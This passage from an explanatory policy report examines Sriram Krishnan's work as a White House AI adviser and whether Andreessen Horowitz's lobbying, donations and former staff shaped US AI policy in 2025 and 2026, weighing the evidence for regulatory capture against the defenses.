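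His work on exports is easier to see because much of it was public. He traveled with Vance to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in a delegation that included nobody from the government's AI Safety Institute. In May he went to the Gulf ahead of Trump's visit and held talks with Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, about American AI technology. "We want American A.I. to spread," he said of the trip. That month the administration dropped a Biden rule that would have capped chip sales to many countries and announced large AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Krishnan probably played a part in those deals, but Trump and several cabinet members were negotiating too.

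In September 2025 Krishnan attended the signing of a technology agreement with Britain, which came with promises of more than $40 billion in investment from American companies. By December the United States had paused its side of the agreement, according to a New York Times report that the Revolving Door Project cites. American officials blamed British food rules, online safety rules and taxes on digital services. The episode suggests that an AI adviser has little control over a technology agreement once it becomes part of a wider trade dispute.

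Chip sales to China were more contentious. The administration lifted a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip there in July 2025, the same month it published the AI Action Plan, which called denying advanced chips to adversaries a matter of national security. Krishnan defended such exports, citing market share, but no source shows that he made the decision to lift the ban.

Ball thought there was a legitimate case for selling some chips to China, since Chinese companies that rely on American hardware have less reason to build their own. But he objected to the lack of a clear rule. He argued that the government should decide how much better than China's best chip an exported chip may be, and how many of these chips companies may sell. Factories can produce only a limited number of advanced chips, so every one that goes to China is unavailable to an American buyer.

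The early-access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI follow most directly from the Action Plan. They resemble those OpenAI and Anthropic made under President Biden in 2024. The only evidence of Krishnan's role is the Bloomberg report about the team that helped persuade the three companies. His farewell list omits the agreements, but this is weak evidence against his involvement because the list covered accomplishments from the previous year.

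Such access lets officials check a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, but a voluntary agreement does not give them the power to stop its release.

### After Krishnan left

Policy was already changing in Krishnan's last month. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security, and the Commerce Department later imposed its export controls on Anthropic. When Krishnan announced his departure, Trump was also considering whether the government should buy stakes in AI companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). These moves differed sharply from the "let them cook" approach Krishnan had recommended nine months earlier. Even so, he predicted around the time he left there would be no "FDA for AI".

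On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

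Krishnan's prediction has been literally correct so far. The companies in the accord do not need an auditor's permission to release a model, and they choose and pay the auditors themselves. But the White House now expects outsiders to check the companies' safety work, an expectation that was not in the Action Plan.

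## Whether Andreessen Horowitz's positions became government policy

Andreessen Horowitz had unusually good access to the Trump White House, and federal AI policy in 2025 matched much of what the firm had asked for. The best evidence that the firm changed a decision is Bloomberg's report that it helped draft the December 2025 order against state AI laws. No comparable account has emerged for the AI Action Plan, and some decisions in 2026 went against the firm's stated views.

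### What "influence" can mean

People who say that Andreessen Horowitz influenced AI policy may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that the firm had access to officials, that its views matched the policy, that its efforts caused the policy, or that the policy served the firm at the public's expense.

Access is the easiest to show, because calendars, lobbying filings or attendees' accounts of meetings would be enough. But officials can meet a lobbyist and ignore him. In July 2024 the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, complained on a podcast that President Biden would not see them. They had met his chief of staff and his national security adviser, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, but those meetings did not get them the policy they wanted.

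Comparing Andreessen Horowitz's published demands with what the government did is enough to show whether they match. But a match is weak evidence that the firm influenced policy if many others made the same demand or the president already agreed with it.

Showing that a16z influenced a policy requires a reason to think the policy would have been different without the firm. Strong evidence would be an a16z draft whose wording appeared in an order, a participant's account of officials changing course after a call with the firm, or the adoption of a demand that only a16z had made.

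The strongest claim is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets government to serve it instead of the public. A critic who alleges it must show that a16z's influence caused the policy and that the policy left the public worse off than a realistic alternative would have, since a policy can enrich a16z and still be good for the country.

### Donations, lobbying and former staff

Andreessen and Horowitz publicly backed Trump in July 2024, but published figures for their donations differ. The Revolving Door Project's profile of Krishnan reports that each man gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC. Its profile of Andreessen reports that he gave $4.5 million to the same super PAC and $844,600 to a joint fund for Trump's campaign and the Republican Party. The lower figure may cover only an early payment. Their firm, a16z, gave far more to the crypto industry's super PAC,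 Fairshake, and its affiliates, which received $47 million from the firm in the 2024 elections.

The Krishnan profile also says that a16z spent $100,000 on lobbying Congress in 2024, which is far too low. TechCrunch reviewed the filings and found that the firm spent $1.8 million that year and $950,000 in 2023 (Alamalhodaei, 2025, *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*). Bloomberg reported $3.53 million for 2025. The three figures total $6.28 million, close to the $6.24 million in the Revolving Door Project's own profile of Andreessen.

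The $100,000 is probably what a16z paid one outside lobbying firm, Cornerstone Government Affairs. The profile says the money was for technology, blockchain, crypto and energy issues, and Congress.wiki lists much the same subjects for Cornerstone's work for a16z. The profile's $30,000 for 2023 also looks like a payment to another outside firm, McDermott, which lobbied for a16z on AI in health care.

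These sums are large for a venture firm but ordinary for a technology company. a16z spent $1.49 million in 2025 up to August, against $120,000 for its rival Sequoia Capital, according to The American Bazaar. Meta spent $5.8 million in one quarter of 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, more than a16z spent all year. OpenAI's $920,000 that quarter was close to a16z's quarterly average.

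The firm's filing for January to March 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), covers the weeks when OSTP was collecting ideas for the Action Plan. It lists contacts on AI with the House and Senate only, and lists the White House under digital assets. People from the firm could still have discussed AI with the White House without the filing showing it, because the disclosure law exempts written comments that answer a public request, and a founder who phones the president may not count as a lobbyist.

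In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favors light regulation and a single federal rulebook for AI. Citation Needed's campaign-finance tracker, *Leading the Future*, shows that the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. The Revolving Door Project lists $50 million from a16z and $25 million from Andreessen, but the tracker shows only $50 million from a16z in total, so the two entries appear to overlap. NOTUS reported that the network's claim to have raised $125 million in late 2025 included nonprofit groups.

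The network gained little from its spending in the November 2026 elections. The most it spent in a competitive race was about $5 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost, in Montana and North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. Nearly all the network's wins came in safe seats. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

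The network's most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman then withdrew a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Fairshake also had a poor year, with about half of the $154.5 million it spent going to losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

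This spending cannot explain the Action Plan, because Leading the Future launched a month after the plan came out. The threat of spending may still have made members of Congress cautious before the elections, but Hashim expects them to fear it much less now.

Krishnan is the only former a16z partner publicly linked to writing national AI policy. Scott Kupor heads the agency that manages federal hiring, and Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow at the firm, was acting chief AI officer at the health department before joining OpenAI in March 2026. Andreessen joined PCAST, the president's science council, that month, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. By then the White House had issued the Action Plan and the December order.

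### How the firm's demands compare with policy

While Krishnan was still a partner at the firm, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) set out its general position that bad government policy was the main threat to start-ups, or "Little Tech". In March 2025 a16z answered OSTP's request for ideas on the Action Plan. The demands below come from the firm's summary of that submission, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025).

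| What a16z asked for | What the government did | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for open-weight models | The Action Plan backed them, with modest practical steps | Meta, Stanford researchers |
| Federal instead of state rules for AI models | Mild wording in the plan, then the December 2025 order; Congress has not passed preemption | OpenAI, Google |
| Rules on harmful uses, not on how companies develop models | Mostly followed in 2025, less so from June 2026 | Many technology companies |
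| A national institute to give start-ups computing power, data and testing tools | No institute; the plan backed an easier market for computing power | University researchers, who also wanted shared computing power |
| Confirmation that copyright law lets developers train models on protected works | Nothing in the plan; Trump supported the idea in a speech | OpenAI, Google |

The match on open-weight models is almost no evidence of a16z's influence. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute with no venture fund, put "open innovation" first among its four recommendations. OpenAI and Google asked for preemption and freedom to train on copyrighted works in their submissions to the same request.

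The government did not create the proposed National AI Competitiveness Institute, the most distinctive item on a16z's list. If officials had been working from that list, the institute should have been easy to approve, since it threatened no large company and would have cost little by federal standards. The plan seems instead to draw on ideas that were already popular in the industry and the White House.

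*Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, the Bloomberg investigation by Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), reports that Microsoft and Amazon told lawmakers they could accept compromises on federal AI standards, while a16z rejected significant new rules on development. At the end of 2025, the administration was attacking state AI laws while no federal standard was in place, which was closer to a16z's position than to Microsoft's.

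Policy then moved away from the firm's positions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic because of the model it had built, which is the sort of regulation a16z had argued against. That month Techdirt accused the firm's founders of having wanted access and power all along, since they had backed a president who was now "shutting down AI". The September accord with AI companies was much less of a defeat for the firm. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves", and *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (ABC News, 2026) reported that investors at a San Francisco technology event welcomed the hands-off approach.

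The Anthropic controls make it hard to believe that a16z had lasting control of federal AI policy, but they are weaker evidence about its influence in 2025. Sacks had stepped back by June and Krishnan was about to leave, so the firm may have lost its closest contacts. AI models had also become more capable, which could have changed officials' minds whoever was advising them. a16z may not have minded the controls much, because Anthropic funds the main campaign network opposing Leading the Future.

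### Where the firm may have changed a decision

Current and former White House and congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that Andreessen Horowitz was usually the first outside organization they called about AI proposals. Their contact there was Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. One former White House official said the firm could veto almost any AI proposal. A White House spokesman replied that only Trump had a veto and that the administration served the American people.

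Birnbaum and Seddiq's account of the fight over state laws is the most detailed. In late 2025, Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. A senior Republican aide said McCune was the first person outside government the leaders consulted. He supported the idea and helped coordinate the effort with Sacks, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz. The effort failed, and Trump signed his executive order in December instead. Birnbaum and Seddiq cite a source close to the White House who said a16z helped draft the order.

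The order also repeats a legal argument a16z had promoted, that the dormant commerce clause prevents states from regulating the national market for AI models. Under this doctrine, courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily.

This is good evidence, although it rests on anonymous sources and nobody has published a draft. It probably does not show that a16z caused the order, because Trump, Sacks, Cruz, OpenAI and Google all wanted to limit state laws. The firm more plausibly affected the order's legal reasoning and how aggressive it was. Krishnan reportedly helped draft the order, but no source describes him working on it with his former colleagues.

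Krishnan may have helped the firm without acting on its behalf. Birnbaum and Seddiq found that congressional aides were more willing to deal with a16z's lobbyists because the firm was reputed to be close to him and Sacks. An official cannot prevent this by recusing himself from a decision, because the benefit comes from what other people assume about him.

In a less famous case, the health department proposed in December 2025 to drop rules that make health software developers disclose how they built and tested AI tools and what risks those tools pose to patients. The Revolving Door Project points out that a16z had lobbied that department. The proposal would help a fairly narrow group of companies, so it fits the idea of capture better than a national strategy does. But this doesn't prove that the lobbying led to the proposal, and no evidence connects Krishnan to it.

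### The argument that a16z captured policy

The argument made by critics, including the Revolving Door Project and Bloomberg's sources, depends on four premises all being true. The first is that the firm profits when AI companies face fewer rules. The second is that it spent money to gain access and people from the firm joined the government. The third is that officials adopted its positions because of those ties, and the fourth is that the resulting policy harmed the public.

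Nobody seriously disputes that a16z profits from light regulation. The firm wrote in a policy paper, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), that its funds hold "investments in numerous AI development firms". Critics call the "Little Tech" label misleading because a16z owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and Andreessen sits on Meta's board. Bores told Bloomberg that he had asked the firm how his New York bill should define a small developer. He said it suggested any company with up to $50 billion in annual revenue from AI products, which would have exempted practically everyone.

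The firm also clearly paid for access, but there is no evidence that it placed Krishnan in his job. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time helping Trump's team at Mar-a-Lago (Pringle, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*), and the Revolving Door Project says this included advice on hiring. Trump appointed Krishnan the same month. The timing is suggestive, but Krishnan has said that Sacks recruited him, and no source says that Andreessen recommended him.

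The evidence that officials acted because of these ties is fairly good for the December order but weak for the Action Plan, since Dean Ball wrote most of the plan's text and had thousands of public comments to draw on.

The claim of public harm depends partly on values. Bloomberg Opinion's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) argued that blocking safeguards leaves citizens "gravely exposed" to AI's risks. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* objected instead that the proposed plan confused innovation with protecting Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. If Open Markets is right, the main winners were companies that Andreessen Horowitz says it wants start-ups to challenge. The firm could still gain, since large companies often buy start-ups it has funded.

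The case for capture is incomplete. Critics have shown that a16z had a motive and the means, and they have a credible account of one important decision. But they have not shown that the public would have been better off under a realistic alternative, such as the compromises Microsoft and Amazon were willing to discuss.

### The defense

The standard defense of the revolving door, that government needs technical expertise, applies only partly here. Krishnan had built products used by millions, but little of his experience was in AI, and Ball wrote the plan without having worked at a venture firm. Universities and national laboratories also employ experts, so the need for expertise does not explain why officials would call one investment firm first.

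A better defense is that Trump already had these aims. He promised to cancel Biden's AI order in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen Horowitz's founders endorsed him. His January 2025 order set the Action Plan's goal seven weeks before the firm submitted its recommendations. Those recommendations therefore cannot have set the plan's general direction, though they could have affected its details.

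Krishnan may also have shared his old firm's beliefs without serving its interests. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer, argues, as Vance does, that regulation favors large companies. Someone could sincerely believe that before, during and after working at a16z. When sincere belief and loyalty to the firm lead to the same advice, it is impossible to tell them apart. An issue on which the firm's interests conflicted with Krishnan's stated principles would be a useful test, but no such case is public.

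### Research on other officials

In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (2016), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared the share prices of financial companies with and without ties to Timothy Geithner after news broke in November 2008 that he would become Treasury secretary. The connected companies gained about 6% more by the end of the first full trading day and about 12% more over ten days. They lost ground when a tax problem threatened his confirmation. The researchers suggested that investors expected that, during the crisis, officials would rely on a small circle of people they knew.

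That explanation resembles what the aides told Bloomberg about calling a16z first. However, share prices show what investors expected, not what Geithner did. A Treasury secretary handling bank rescues also had far more power than Krishnan.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found evidence to the contrary. It followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007 for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Overall, the prospect of a private-sector job seemed to make the lawyers tougher, probably because winning cases showed future employers how good they were.

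That result is less reassuring about a White House adviser who later raises a venture fund. A trial lawyer can advertise his skill by beating companies in court, but an investor needs wealthy backers to provide money and founders to accept it, and having been strict with AI companies is unlikely to win over either group.
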